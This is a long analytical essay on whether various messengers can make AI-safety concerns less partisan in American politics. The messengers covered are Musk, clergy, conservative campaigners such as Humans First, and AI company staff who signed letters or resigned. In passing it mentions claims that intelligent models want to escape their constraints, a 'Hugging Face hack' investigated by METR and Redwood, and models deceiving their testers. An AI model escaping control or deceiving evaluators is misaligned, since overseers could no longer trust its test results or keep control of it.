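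Listeners in both parties can't easily tell how much of Musk's warning comes from his rivalry with other AI companies. His fear may still be sincere. He held it before he had a commercial reason to, and he may have founded a competitor because he distrusted the people running the others.

### Why attacks on "doomers" usually spare Musk

Musk has enough ties to effective altruism that critics would probably include a researcher with the same ties on their maps of the movement. Open Philanthropy added money to the research grants funded by his 2015 gift to FLI. In 2022 he recommended a book by William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, as a close match for his own philosophy. MacAskill also reportedly put him in touch with Sam Bankman-Fried.

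David Sacks and his co-hosts had recently called the backlash against AI a "psyop", but they still hosted Musk at the *All-In* summit. He said there that any sufficiently intelligent model seems to want to escape its constraints.

The simplest explanation is party loyalty, since Republicans were counting on Musk's money that autumn. But Musk also asks less of the government than Amodei does, and he talks about abundance along with extinction. Sacks could therefore object to Amodei's policies without criticizing Musk and still be consistent. Unlike Anthropic, Musk also had not refused the Pentagon anything.

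Musk's break with Trump in 2025 can't settle the matter because they fell out over a tax bill and Musk wasn't campaigning on AI at the time. The coming months may be more informative. If Republicans start calling Musk a doomer now that he has disowned MAGA, while his views on AI stay the same, loyalty will be the much better explanation for why they didn't do so earlier.

### How far can one supporter change the party label?

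Musk is mainly useful to AI safety advocates as a counterexample to the charge that only Democrats and their donors worry about extinction. A Republican senator who already worries about it could cite Musk to show colleagues that the concern doesn't mean siding with Democrats.

Musk is less likely to change how voters see the issue. One donor is a much weaker sign of where a party stands than the near-unanimous House support that the students in Cohen's study read about, especially when the party's president says the opposite.

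Democrats may also react to Musk. They spent the campaign attacking him, and when he said he wasn't MAGA, Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona replied that Musk was still getting a subpoena, according to Common Dreams' *'You Are Still Getting a Subpoena'* (2026). Tesla's sales appeared to suffer from his work for Trump, so his politics can evidently put people off a product that has little to do with them.

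Suppose that 80 percent of Democrats and 60 percent of Republicans support a testing rule, and that the parties are equal in size. Musk endorses it, which raises Republican support by 5 points and lowers Democratic support by 5. Overall support stays at 70 percent, while the gap between the parties shrinks from 20 points to 10. In this invented example, his endorsement makes the rule less partisan without making it more popular. Whether that would help a bill depends on whose votes it lacks. Democrats will control Congress from January, so a sponsor will need most of their votes, but most bills will still need some Republican votes in the Senate.

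Musk probably has more influence over politicians than over voters. Senators know he gave $158 million to the committee that defends their seats, so they would have had a strong reason to listen if he had made further donations depend on their support for model testing. There is no sign that he did. His bargaining position is weaker now, since he regrets the spending, most of his candidates in Texas lost, and The Daily Beast's *CNN Data Guru Exposes Brutal Truth Behind Musk’s MAGA Snub* (2026) describes him making friendly remarks about the state's new Democratic governor. If he does move towards the Democrats, Republicans will also find a warning from him much less surprising.

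## Can religious leaders speak across party lines on advanced AI?

Elon Musk's companies and quarrels give listeners reasons to doubt his warnings about AI. A pastor has no AI company to protect, and his congregation formed its opinion of him long before AI became a campaign issue. Religious leaders have spoken about AI often since 2025, but mostly about work, children, war and human dignity. An AI safety group that cites a bishop's worries about chatbots and children as support for the claim that AI could escape human control would misrepresent his position.

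### Losing control of AI

On 21 May 2025 two evangelical ministers, Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez, sent Trump an open letter, which appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Christianity in the Age of AI* (2025). They wanted AI tools that cure diseases, "but not autonomous smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control". Both men had some standing with the president. Perrigo reports in *With Letter to Trump, Evangelical Leaders Join the AI Debate* that Rodriguez had spoken at Trump's first inauguration and that Moore had served on his evangelical board during his first campaign.

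A Republican could agree with everything in Moore and Rodriguez's letter to Trump and still vote against a federal testing law. They wrote that America "must win" the AI race and that they wanted the AI revolution to accelerate responsibly. They mainly asked for an advisory council that would include people of faith and ethicists.

Fox News counted 18 pastors and faith leaders behind the letter. The institute's copy now carries 32 names, including Doug Clay, who leads the Assemblies of God, a Pentecostal denomination. Several others hold posts in that denomination or in Rodriguez's organisation. No signatory lists a Southern Baptist post. A few are laypeople, including one who describes himself only as "Christian and father".

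Moore went further in October 2025, when he signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at almost everything. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be built safely and the public supported it. The Future of Life Institute's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* names three religious signatories:

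- Johnnie Moore, president of the Congress of Christian Leaders
- Walter Kim, president of the National Association of Evangelicals
- Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who advises the pope on AI

Their signatures don't commit the association's churches or the Vatican. Moore and Kim also signed a joint Christian and Jewish statement in Rome that month in favor of keeping AI under human control. Other signatories included Gabriel Salguero of the National Latino Evangelical Coalition and the Israeli author Micah Goodman, according to Christian Daily's *'AI must remain under human control,' say Christian and Jewish leaders*. "Human control" is broad enough that someone worried about hospital software could sign as readily as someone worried about superintelligence. The same few evangelicals keep signing, so counting the statements would overstate how many evangelical leaders have taken a position.

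The Vatican has addressed extinction directly but briefly. *Antiqua et nova* (2025), a note that Pope Francis approved, reports in one of its 117 numbered paragraphs that some researchers fear an "existential risk" from AI, and adds that this danger "demands serious attention". The next paragraph calls deliberate misuse by malicious people the "more immediate and pressing concern". Catastrophic misuse is also part of AI safety, so the note gives advocates some support on both counts, though it refers to the atrocities of history in general rather than to specific threats such as engineered viruses.

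In September 2025 a working group that Benanti assembled asked Francis's successor, Leo XIV, for moral "red lines", including a prohibition on superintelligence. Its members included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Perspectives of Traditional Religions on Positive AI Futures*. An advocate would be wrong to present this request as papal teaching.

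### Work, war and children

Pope Leo published his first encyclical, a formal letter of church teaching, on 25 May 2026. *Magnifica humanitas*, or "Magnificent humanity", is about AI. He called for robust regulation and asked developers to work for the common good instead of profit, according to the Associated Press' *Pope calls for robust regulation of AI* (2026). He also restated the Vatican's opposition to letting AI make decisions about lethal force, as *Pope urges humanity to build a civilization of love* (2026) reports.

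Leo's demand that a person stay in charge of each strike is much narrower than a demand to keep control of a system that might resist being switched off. A Catholic can accept his teaching on weapons without believing that a machine could escape its makers. But Leo asked for more regulation than the evangelicals Moore and Rodriguez, who described the danger that most worries AI safety groups but asked for very little law. The pope's call for robust regulation would cover a testing rule, which listeners could support without fearing extinction.

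American Protestant bodies have concentrated on human dignity and everyday harms. In 2019 Russell Moore, who then led the Southern Baptists' public policy arm, said no issues kept him awake at night like those around technology and AI, but he asked only that people use AI in ways consistent with human dignity, according to Christianity Today (2019). The Southern Baptist Convention's 2023 resolution on AI also rested on human dignity and called for care in developing and regulating the technology, and like Moore's remarks, it was not about losing control of AI.

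Evangelical leaders have also joined the debate over state AI laws. In June 2025 the Logos & Sofia coalition (2025), a working group of faith leaders, wrote to the Republican and Democratic leaders of both chambers of Congress to oppose a federal ban on state AI rules. The National Association of Evangelicals' *Faith Leaders Oppose Federal Moratorium on Artificial Intelligence* explains the association's support by citing AI in schools, workplaces, hospitals and homes. Faith leaders sent Congress a similar letter that November, when the ban looked likely to return in a defence bill. These letters could help preserve laws about catastrophic risk, such as California's SB 53, even though the signatories were mainly thinking of other harms.

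Gerrit Gong, one of the Twelve Apostles who help lead the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, said in October 2025 that profit-driven companies should not set society's "AI moral compass". He asked for caution to prevent unintended consequences, which might include losing control of AI, though he did not specify that.

Jewish and Muslim leaders have said less about this danger, and much of the Muslim work comes from outside the United States. Nigerian Christian and Muslim leaders met in Abuja in November 2024 and agreed that religious leaders should help steer their country's use of AI. A Muslim contributor to the Future of Life Institute's website defended people's freedom to refuse AI in their devices and institutions. These concerns are closer to those of a Republican who dislikes surveillance cameras than to those of a researcher who studies deceptive models.

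Some preachers link AI to the end of the world. Mint's *AI has a god problem* reports that Joseph Hutchinson, a Baptist pastor in Orangeburg, South Carolina, told his congregation of about 150 that "AI wants to be God" and placed it in the Book of Revelation. Hutchinson says his congregation is more anxious about AI than about wars or the economy, but he also says that predictions of doom lead people to conclude that "the Bible must be right". A believer who sees catastrophe as prophecy may pray and see no need for a law requiring AI testing.

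### Religious outreach and its funders

The Future of Life Institute has paid for a good deal of this activity. Its *Request for Proposals on religious projects* offered up to $1.5 million in grants of $30,000 to $300,000 and lists 16 funded projects. If the full amount was awarded, the average grant was about $94,000. Seven of the projects appear to be aimed at Americans.

| Audience | What the grant pays for |
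|---|---|
| Followers of The Gospel Coalition, an evangelical website | Podcast episodes, conference sessions and leader training on theologically sound uses of AI |
| Evangelical congregations | Small-group sessions and media work on what AI can do and its risks |
| Pastors, through Wheaton College | A curriculum on the spiritual and psychological dangers of social AI |
| Presbyterian and other clergy and congregations | Monthly online sessions, from child safety to existential questions |
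| Catholics, through the media organisation New Polity | A Washington event celebrating "Magnificent Humanity" |
| Latter-day Saints | A conference and a new multifaith AI council in Utah |
| Reform rabbis | Education about AI, social justice and partnerships with other faiths |

Applicants had to identify red lines, meaning uses of AI that their tradition regards as totally unacceptable. FLI let each group choose its own, but offered the evangelical letter's sentence about uncontrollable machines as an example and stressed the need to avoid uncontrollable systems. Several projects in the table are still about pastoral care or ordinary uses of AI. FLI barred recipients from spending the money on lobbying or candidates.

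FLI also supports a programme by the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) and the group AI and Faith to write teaching materials for congregations, according to IST's *IST and AI and Faith Launch Religious Voices and Responsible AI Initiative*. In 2026 FLI's chair, Max Tegmark, helped coordinate a declaration of 34 principles that Moore's Congress of Christian Leaders signed alongside labour unions, the progressive group Public Citizen and Steve Bannon. FLI launched an $8 million advertising campaign the same month as the declaration, according to TAG24's *Left, right, and faithful unite in coalition demanding human control over AI*. That is more than five times the maximum for the religious grants.

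The Dossier's *The Missionaries of AI Doom* accuses groups linked to effective altruism of "paying faith communities to carry their regulatory agenda". It points out that FLI representatives distributed the 2025 evangelical letter to journalists and that FLI sponsored a conference where Tegmark and Moore shared a panel. Both points are accurate, and FLI's own account adds that the letter was launched at that conference. A sceptical evangelical can therefore find the letter's link to an AI safety group within a few minutes, though none of this shows that FLI paid Moore or wrote his letter.

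Other parts of the attack are weaker. The Dossier calls FLI "leftist" and says the effective altruism movement bankrolls it, but Vitalik Buterin supplied most of FLI's money. The Dossier also claims that Gong invoked effective altruism "as the height of morality". Gong's words were "We still need effective altruism", followed by a plea for care and caution. He may have meant the movement or simply altruism that works, but neither meaning supports the Dossier's claim that he treated it as the height of morality.

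Effective altruists helped the critics when their own opportunities board advertised FLI's programme in *Request for Proposals, Religious Projects* and filed it under several headings, including "Building effective altruism". Whoever chose that heading was probably just sorting a database, but a hostile writer could quote it to any pastor who took the money. The November 2025 letter on state laws has a similar weakness, because its host, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), has received money from Coefficient Giving.

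Churches can get money for work on AI from donors outside effective altruism. Heinzekehr reports in *Institute for Ethics and the Common Good awards faith and AI* that a University of Notre Dame institute awarded more than $800,000 to 12 organisations exploring the ethical and spiritual implications of AI, and had over 160 applicants. A pastor with a grant from a Catholic university would be much harder to describe as someone paid to speak for effective altruists.

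### Lessons from climate change and immigration

According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pope elevates AI ethics to a religious imperative with first encyclical* (2026), Leo has made the ethics of AI a religious imperative, as Francis did with climate change a decade earlier. The comparison should worry anyone who hopes a pope can win over conservatives. Li and colleagues (2016), in *Cross-Pressuring Conservative Catholics?*, surveyed 2,755 Americans, more than 700 of them Catholic, around the release of Francis's encyclical in June 2015. Liberals who had heard of the encyclical were more concerned about climate change than liberals who hadn't, while conservatives who had heard of it were less concerned than those who hadn't. Conservative Catholics who knew about it tended to rate the pope as less credible on climate.

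The researchers suggest that these Catholics felt pulled between their church and their political side, and resolved the conflict by deciding that the pope was no authority on the subject. That is plausible, but the study compared people who knew about the encyclical with people who didn't, so the same pattern could appear even if nobody had changed their mind. For example, imagine that 40 of 100 conservative Catholics already distrusted Francis on climate, and that 60 percent of them heard of the encyclical because they follow politics closely, compared with 30 percent of the other 60. Distrust would then be 57 percent among those who knew of the encyclical (24 of 42) and 28 percent among the rest (16 of 58).

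Evangelical leaders had campaigned for immigration reform, which many Republican politicians opposed. In *How Far Does Social Group Influence Reach?*, Margolis (2018) tested these leaders' appeals in experiments and found that they made white evangelicals more supportive of reform. So religious leaders can sometimes move followers away from the position their party affiliation would predict.

Two differences might explain why evangelicals followed their leaders when conservative Catholics apparently discounted theirs. The evangelical leaders were mostly conservatives themselves, so few listeners could dismiss them as political opponents. Republicans in Congress were also divided over immigration, whereas the parties were already firmly opposed on climate change by 2015. But the two studies also used different methods, and comparing two cases can't show which difference mattered.

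AI lies somewhere between immigration reform and climate change. Republican lawmakers disagree about its risks, as they did about immigration reform, but Trump's "hoax" posts linked it to climate change. Religious leaders who warned about AI in 2025 were speaking on an open question, but repeating the warning now means contradicting the president.

### Leo XIV and the administration

Pope Leo clashed with Trump's supporters before he wrote about AI. In September 2025 he questioned whether someone who opposes abortion but accepts the "inhuman treatment of immigrants" in the United States is really pro-life, and the White House press secretary rejected that description. A conservative Catholic who remembers the exchange has a reason to discount Leo's politics, as others had with Francis.

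The launch of the encyclical may have given Leo's critics another reason to discount his message. Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, spoke at the Vatican presentation, according to *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI* (2026), a report on the US bishops' website. The Vatican has held talks with technology companies, including Google and LinkedIn, for nearly a decade, so inviting one was not unusual. But the Pentagon was in a legal fight with Anthropic at the time, and critics can point to a photograph of Leo greeting one of the company's founders.

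The pope has one advantage with this administration. Vice-President JD Vance, a Catholic, told Ross Douthat of The New York Times in May 2025 that the church, unlike the American government, was equipped to give moral leadership on AI. He said this a year before Leo asked for robust regulation, and he may not have had regulation in mind. Even so, the quotation is very useful to a Catholic advocate who wants a hearing in the White House.

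The industry also has religious advocates. Mother Jones (2026) describes a religious right divided between AI enthusiasts and sceptics. Peter Thiel of Palantir, Katherine Boyle of Andreessen Horowitz and Trae Stephens of the weapons company Anduril argue for technology in Christian terms. A conservative churchgoer may therefore hear one Christian warn that AI is an idol and another praise it, and can follow whichever they already agree with.

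### Trust in pastors

The Institute for Security and Technology describes religious leaders as among the most trusted voices in many communities, but in a Gallup poll in late 2024, only 30 percent of Americans rated clergy's honesty and ethics as high or very high. People may still trust their own pastor much more than clergy in general, as they often do with their own member of Congress, but that trust would not extend beyond the pastor's own congregation. No published survey from 2026 appears to have asked evangelicals whether they trust pastors on AI, let alone on the risk of extinction.

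Trust also depends on the claim. A pastor's congregation knows he shares its values, so it is less likely to suspect that his warning about AI serves the other party. He can credibly say that worrying about AI is compatible with being a Christian and a conservative. But the congregation has no reason to think he can judge whether a model would deceive its testers. For that claim he needs other support, such as an engineer from the congregation or a real incident like the Hugging Face hack.

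Churches would be a good place to measure this, because organisers could choose at random which congregations get a programme such as FLI's small-group sessions first. The study would need more people than an ordinary survey experiment, since members of one church tend to think alike. If each church has *m* participants and the correlation between their answers is ρ, researchers must multiply the usual sample by

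1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ.

With 50 participants per church and a correlation of 0.05 (an invented but modest figure), the multiplier is 3.45. Detecting a 5-point change in support for a testing rule ordinarily takes about 1,570 people in each group. Here it would take about 5,400 in each group, which means 108 churches that have held the sessions and 108 still waiting for them. A study of 20 churches in each group could reliably detect only changes of about 12 points or more. Such a study would still be useful, because a pastor who returns to the subject for weeks could have a larger effect than a single advertisement.

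### Choosing a religious messenger

Moore and Rodriguez are the most promising messengers for telling evangelicals who support Trump that nobody should build machines they can't control. They praised the president warmly in 2025, writing that he led the world "by Divine Providence", so a charge of disloyalty would be hard to sustain. They would lose some of that protection if they asked him to slow AI down, and they would be more credible if FLI had no involvement in their letters. Moore also founded a public relations firm, which suspicious listeners might question too.

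Kim's association has the broader agenda. It issued a policy statement on AI in autumn 2026, and its earlier letters give evangelicals reasons unrelated to extinction for defending state laws. Those reasons may be enough to persuade a Republican legislator who cares about families and local control.

Leo will probably do best with moderate and liberal Catholics on regulation, work and autonomous weapons, though many of them need little persuading. He might have more influence with Catholic bishops, universities and schools, which can repeat the teaching in their own names to conservatives who no longer listen to the Vatican. Gong's audience is smaller, but it includes many members of Utah's Republican-led legislature, which has considered AI safety bills. A cautious sentence from an apostle could matter more there than a papal encyclical does in Washington.

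## Can conservative campaigners and AI company staff avoid the partisan label?

Conservative campaigners and AI company staff both warned about AI in 2026, and critics looked for effective-altruist money behind both groups. The campaigners, like pastors, can vouch for their community's values but not for what an AI model might do. The staff know the models, but many Republicans distrust their employers and their politics.

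### What the conservatives ask for

Conservatives who want limits on AI mostly talk about something other than extinction.

| Campaigner | Main requests | Reasons they stress |
|---|---|---|
| Senator Josh Hawley | Federal testing before release | National security, civil liberties, jobs |
| Steve Bannon | Government review before release | Human control over AI, distrust of technology companies |
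| Institute for Family Studies | Safeguards for families, more distance between the government and large AI companies | Children and family life |
| Alliance for a Better Future | Child-safety laws in Congress and the states | Children, workers, national security |
| Humans First | Mandatory testing, export controls, visa restrictions, a stop to data centres | Ordinary people against technology billionaires |

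Hawley comes closest to voicing the worry about losing control of AI. At a Senate subcommittee hearing on "rogue AI", he displayed a slide about the Hugging Face hack, according to a viewer's account in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi. The viewer, who sympathises with AI safety, thought every senator present wanted new legislation and tougher liability for developers.

The letter that Bannon and others sent Trump in May asked for an executive order making safety tests mandatory. It compared powerful models with nuclear material and aircraft, which the government already controls, according to The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models*. It covered biological weapons and attacks on infrastructure, and so dealt more with catastrophic misuse than with AI systems escaping their developers' control. Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies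 and Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute (FLI) both signed it.

State Republicans have another reason to resist Washington, which is that they want to keep their own laws. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Big Tech in the Crosshairs of New Coalition With Lots to Spend* that the White House tried at least twice to kill AI child-safety bills, in Utah and Florida. Byron Donalds, Florida's governor-elect, has supported state AI rules anyway. A governor can defend such rules without any opinion on whether AI could cause extinction, and the same defence of state powers protects laws about catastrophic risk.

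Talking about children and jobs also makes sense with voters. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who work on AI safety, found that the public ranks existential risk below job losses and damage to relationships, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. But support won on those grounds may not last. The White House's national AI framework of March 2026 already called for measures to protect children. Congress could pass strong versions of them, override state laws on everything else, and satisfy many of these campaigners without requiring any tests for dangerous capabilities.

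### Humans First

Critics tied Humans First to a Democratic donor even though its messenger's loyalty to Trump was beyond dispute. The idea for Humans First came from Joe Allen, who covered AI for Bannon's *War Room* podcast. According to Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI*, Allen never believed that AI would lead to collective ruin, but he thought the "doomers" had arguments good enough to start a social movement.

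In the summer of 2025 he began talks with Oliver Zhang and Dan Hendrycks, who run the Center for AI Safety (CAIS). Zhang and a CAIS colleague incorporated the organisation that became Humans First in California in January 2026, and CAIS lent it money to get started. CAIS staff also asked Brendan Steinhauser to suggest someone to lead the conservative half, and he recommended Amy Kremer. Steinhauser is a former Tea Party organiser who now leads the Alliance for Secure AI.

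Kremer had organised some of the earliest Tea Party protests and founded Women for Trump. She helped get the permit for the rally near the White House on 6 January 2021, though she did not join the attack on the Capitol that followed. Steinhauser wanted her because she can get large numbers of ordinary people to join street protests.

Humans First launched in March 2026 as a nonpartisan movement. Kremer led its right-wing coalition, and Alexander McCoy, a progressive organiser, led its left-wing one. The group held nine town halls in one month, which Allen advertised on *War Room*, according to Spitfire News. Allen appeared at a New York church hall meeting that Jeremy Ornstein, once prominent in the anti-Trump Sunrise Movement, had helped to organise. Exactly a month after that meeting, Humans First announced that it was now a conservative organisation with Kremer as its chair. The left-wing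 staff would form a separate group.

Kremer told the Washington Examiner that bringing the two sides together was a great idea in theory but "just wasn't going to work". She said that left and right have different vocabularies and ways of working. She also told Transformer that her followers wanted Trump and the other side's disliked him, so formal ties to one group made it harder for the other to trust its leaders.

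Her explanation is plausible, and it matches the super PACs' decision to keep a separate arm for each party. It doesn't explain why Humans First split only a month after its launch, when its left and right coalitions were already separate. In Transformer's view, attacks on the group's origins, mostly on X and in private conversations in Washington, played a significant part. Allen left over the split because he wanted a movement that belonged to neither side.

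### Who paid for Humans First?

Kremer told the Washington Examiner that Humans First had taken no money from Dustin Moskovitz. She added that he had not given to CAIS for several years, and that CAIS had spun off Humans First before she joined.

The first claim may be literally true, but it leaves out the loan from CAIS. Open Philanthropy gave CAIS more than $10.5 million between November 2022 and early 2024, so CAIS had relied heavily on Moskovitz's money. By August 2026 Humans First had not repaid the loan, and Kremer would not disclose its size. It is unclear whether the group has other large funders. Steinhauser said CAIS staff were still looking for a conservative leader when he suggested Kremer. His account is hard to reconcile with the claim about the spin-off, unless she meant the date she became chair.

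These details come mainly from Transformer, whose primary funder is Coefficient Giving. Transformer disclosed this in the article, which is largely unfavourable to Humans First.

The Washington Examiner published its article on 18 May, the day Humans First released the letter to Trump. The paper asked whether Kremer could be the "witting or unwitting conservative face" of a movement launched by effective altruists, and relayed the Bull Moose Project's accusation that the AI safety network hires Republicans as cover. It gave the letter's request little more than a sentence. It quoted Kremer's denials at length, but also wrote that "its early funding" came from Open Philanthropy, without making clear whether "its" meant CAIS or Humans First. A reader could easily conclude that Moskovitz had founded Humans First.

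The attacks continued after the group became openly conservative. The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars* had already argued that the group's "genius lies not in its ideas, but in its packaging". When Kremer took over, The Dossier claimed vindication and called her "window dressing".

In July, Humans First held protests against data centres in several states. Townhall's *There's a Hidden Left-Wing Network Powering the 'Conservative' Rebellion Against Data Centers* (2026) concluded from a Fox News review that Green Party figures and Democratic-aligned activists were "behind" the group. The review found that a chapter of the Illinois Green Party had organised one of the protests, and that several others drew few people. But Humans First had invited local groups to sign up as hosts, so a Green host is evidence that people of different parties dislike data centres, not that the Greens control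 Humans First. The people who incorporated the group worked for CAIS, not for the Greens.

At a protest in New Jersey, Transformer found Democrats, Republicans and people who disliked both parties. Few of them knew more about Humans First than its name. Some progressives had written to the local organiser beforehand, worried that the group was too conservative. So Kremer's background lost her some support on the left and did not protect her from conservative attacks.

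The critics have undisclosed donors too. Jordan Schachtel, who publishes The Dossier, advises Innovation Council Action, a nonprofit that promised to spend $100 million on Trump's AI agenda and does not have to disclose its funders. Almost three months after that promise, Transformer's *What's happened to MAGA's $100m AI push?* found no record of any election spending.

Kremer campaigned for Trump for years before she had any connection with CAIS, so its money can't explain her politics, though it may help explain why she now campaigns about AI. A conservative listener can therefore be sure that she shares his values and still wonder who chose the subject. By October the group had also demanded visa restrictions, which few effective altruists would have written for it. The demand appeared alongside export controls in its "America First AI Policy", according to Gold (2026), in *Conservative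 AI safety group proposes export controls, visa restrictions*.

If another conservative group has an unexpected funder, critics will probably find out, and they do more damage when the group hasn't named the funder first. Kremer has refused to give the size of the loan, so critics can imagine any figure. Public First Action faces a similar risk with its $15 million project to win conservative support for AI safeguards (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*). The group's largest known donor is Anthropic, and most of its other donors are anonymous. A Republican who repeats the project's arguments in good faith may later have to answer for both Anthropic's funding and the anonymous donations.

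### Alliance for a Better Future and its election memo

The Alliance for a Better Future launched on 23 March 2026 under Janet Kelly, a Virginia Republican. It grew out of earlier campaigns to protect children online, and its launch video featured parents whose children had come to harm after using chatbots. Kelly said technology companies were seeking "regulatory and legal amnesty", according to Axios' *New conservative group launches push for tougher AI rules* (2026).

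Nine organisations sit on Alliance for Better Future's policy council, including the Institute for Family Studies and the National Center on Sexual Exploitation. The group's *Pro-Innovation, Pro-Family Organization Launches To Fight for AI Safeguards* (2026) also listed the Heritage Foundation. The Daily Signal repeated this but later corrected its report to say that Heritage was not a member.

The council's chair, Brad Littlejohn, writes more broadly about technology in *Fighting for a Better Future*, arguing that the state may have to say no when "hacking the human person gets too easy". This argument could justify a ban on seductive chatbots for teenagers, but it has little bearing on whether a model might deceive its testers.

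The alliance planned to spend at least $10 million in 2026. It does not appear to have said where the money comes from. Child-safety campaigns have had their own donors for years, so this lack of disclosure isn't evidence of effective-altruist funding. But a new organisation with a budget that size probably relies on a few large donors, and after Humans First, critics know to check who they are. If they found Coefficient Giving or Anthropic among them, the established conservative groups on the council would be embarrassed too.

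After the midterms, the alliance told Republicans in a memo that their closeness to technology companies had cost them votes. Other conservative campaigners made similar criticisms. Miller and Morris report in *الولايات المتحدة تنقلب على أباطرة وادي السيليكون*, a Financial Times article published in Arabic, that Kremer accused the party of betting on AI money and ignoring its voters, and that Steinhauser wanted the party to distance itself from Elon Musk, Jensen Huang and David Sacks. They also report that Republican campaign groups had received more than $600 million from technology donors.

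Democrats thought the connection would hurt Republicans. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 races for Congress and governorships in which Democrats or their allies ran advertisements about holding technology companies to account. It found only two such advertisements between 2020 and 2024. The group, which wants Democrats to keep using the message, argues that so many campaigns would not have paid for it unless their own polling had shown that it worked. But polling can show that voters like a message without showing that it changes their vote, and campaigns also copy one another. The count also mixes AI with other subjects, since the most common themes were the cost of living and corruption in Washington.

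Not all Republicans who dislike the alliance with technology companies consider it the main cause of defeat. McHugh, Sutton and colleagues report in *Big Tech goes down with GOP* that Evan Swarztrauber, a Republican technology consultant, put the Iran war and its effects at home among voters' main concerns. He added that the party's association with "unconstrained Big Tech and runaway AI" was not helping. The polls that placed AI near the bottom of voters' reasons support his ranking. The alliance's claim is believable if it means that Republicans lost some votes this way, but nobody has shown that those votes decided control of Congress.

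The memo may still be effective because it appeals to Republicans' interest in winning, so even a congressman who thinks human extinction from AI is science fiction can act on it. It is weak evidence, though, since a group founded to oppose technology companies would probably have blamed them for any Republican defeat. He may also notice that the memo agrees with the Democrats' advertisements. Laura Loomer, a far-right influencer, predicted that the technology companies would now go back to supporting the left. If she is right, Republicans will have fewer donors to protect and a new reason to regulate the companies.

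### Staff who sign and staff who resign

AI company employees can't claim Kremer's loyalty to Trump, but some have given up a good deal to speak. In July, 1,300 employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter asking the government to slow automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. Six weeks later, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and published a post accusing OpenAI and Anthropic of "gambling with our lives".

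Economists call an action a costly signal when it would be too expensive for someone who lacked the belief or quality that it signals. Let *c* be what a person loses by speaking out, *b* what he gains in publicity or future work, and *v* the value he places on warning people if he believes the warning. A person who doesn't believe it speaks only if *b* is greater than *c*. A believer speaks if *b* + *v* is greater than *c*. Speaking out therefore separates the two when

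*b* < *c* < *b* + *v*.

Suppose an engineer would lose $2 million in pay and shares by resigning, but gain attention worth $500,000. If he didn't believe his own warning, he would stay to avoid the net loss of $1.5 million, so resigning suggests that he probably cares about the warning at least that much. These figures are invented, but NDTV reported in September that Coxon left before his Anthropic shares had vested, so he seems to have given up a substantial sum. Robert O'Callahan, who worked on faster AI chips at Google, resigned later because he thought AI was already advancing too quickly, thezvi reports.

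A signature costs much less. If a slowdown would reduce the value of an employee's shares by $1 million, and his signature raises the chance of a slowdown by one in 100,000, signing costs him $10 on average. His employer is also unlikely to punish one signatory among 1,300. The letter is valuable more because people at every leading American AI company signed it, which makes it hard to describe as Anthropic's plan to burden its rivals.

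Giving up a career shows that a person is sincere but doesn't show that he is right. A critic can also ask whether *b* was larger than it looked, because someone who leaves a company may expect a job with an AI safety group that philanthropists fund. There is no evidence that anyone promised Coxon such a job, but if he takes one, his resignation will look like less of a sacrifice.

Giving up a fortune to resign is stronger evidence that someone isn't motivated by profit than that he isn't motivated by party loyalty. A Democrat can sincerely fear AI, and a Republican who thinks of Anthropic as a Democratic company may assume that Coxon is a Democrat. Still, the resignation is some evidence against a partisan motive, because an Anthropic employee who mainly wanted to help Democrats could keep his shares and donate some of the proceeds.

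Mowshowitz argues in thezvi that if warnings about extinction were marketing, AI companies would encourage them. Instead, he writes, they discourage current staff from discussing it, and Palisade Research's interviews on the subject were mostly with people who had already left. This is some evidence that the warnings aren't marketing, but companies also like to control their marketing, and one could want its chief executive to discuss the danger while its engineers kept quiet.

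The resignation got lawmakers' attention. Nate Soares, who has long argued that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, said that about six representatives came to a meeting he had planned with one, and that they asked how much time was left. According to Mowshowitz, most of the new interest came from Democrats. If Democrats respond first to a warning from staff, Republicans can come to see it as Democratic, whatever the staff believe.

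### The Stanford Review's links

The Stanford Review, a student publication, argues that effective altruists used the Hugging Face hack, the July letter and Coxon's resignation in a planned campaign for a government slowdown. Some of the links it reports are well supported, but others are wrong.

Page Hedley leads Guidelight AI Standards, one of the two nonprofits that helped organise the letter. The Review reports that he spoke at an effective altruism conference in 2016 and was a director at Longview Philanthropy from 2024 to 2025, which ties him to the movement. The Review adds that Longview received $17.9 million from Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund, but the fund collapsed in 2022, before Hedley joined Longview.

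Steven Adler, Guidelight's other leader, once worked at the Roots of Progress Institute. The Review calls the institute's founder, Jason Crawford, a "fellow effective altruist" but offers no evidence, and Crawford is better known for championing technological and industrial progress. The Review leaves out that Adler is also a former OpenAI safety researcher, which seems a more obvious reason for him to help AI company staff write to the government.

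In April Adler donated to Jobs and Democracy PAC, which receives most of its money from Public First Action, a nonprofit that the Review says Anthropic "primarily" funds. That description is wrong on the known figures. Public First Action had more than $50 million in cash by mid-April, according to Axios, while Anthropic had given it $20 million. Anthropic also barred the use of its gift in federal elections, so Transformer calculated that at least $5.5 million the nonprofit passed to its super PACs came from other, unnamed donors. Adler and Anthropic supported the same network, but that doesn't show that one guided the other.

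Encode AI, the second nonprofit behind the letter, receives money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and FLI. The Review says Jaan Tallinn founded and leads both funders. The fund is his grant programme, but he is only one of FLI's several co-founders. Anthony Aguirre is another, according to AI Chief, and a third, Max Tegmark, chairs it. Most of FLI's money came from Vitalik Buterin, so Encode's FLI funding traces back to him rather than to Tallinn.

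The research groups METR and Redwood Research investigated the hack and published a 91-page report in August. Their founders and the people who wrote the report have long-standing connections to effective altruism, which the Review documents at length, including whom one founder used to date. These connections would matter if the report had invented or exaggerated the attack, but OpenAI and Hugging Face had disclosed it themselves in July, and the Review doesn't identify any error in the report.

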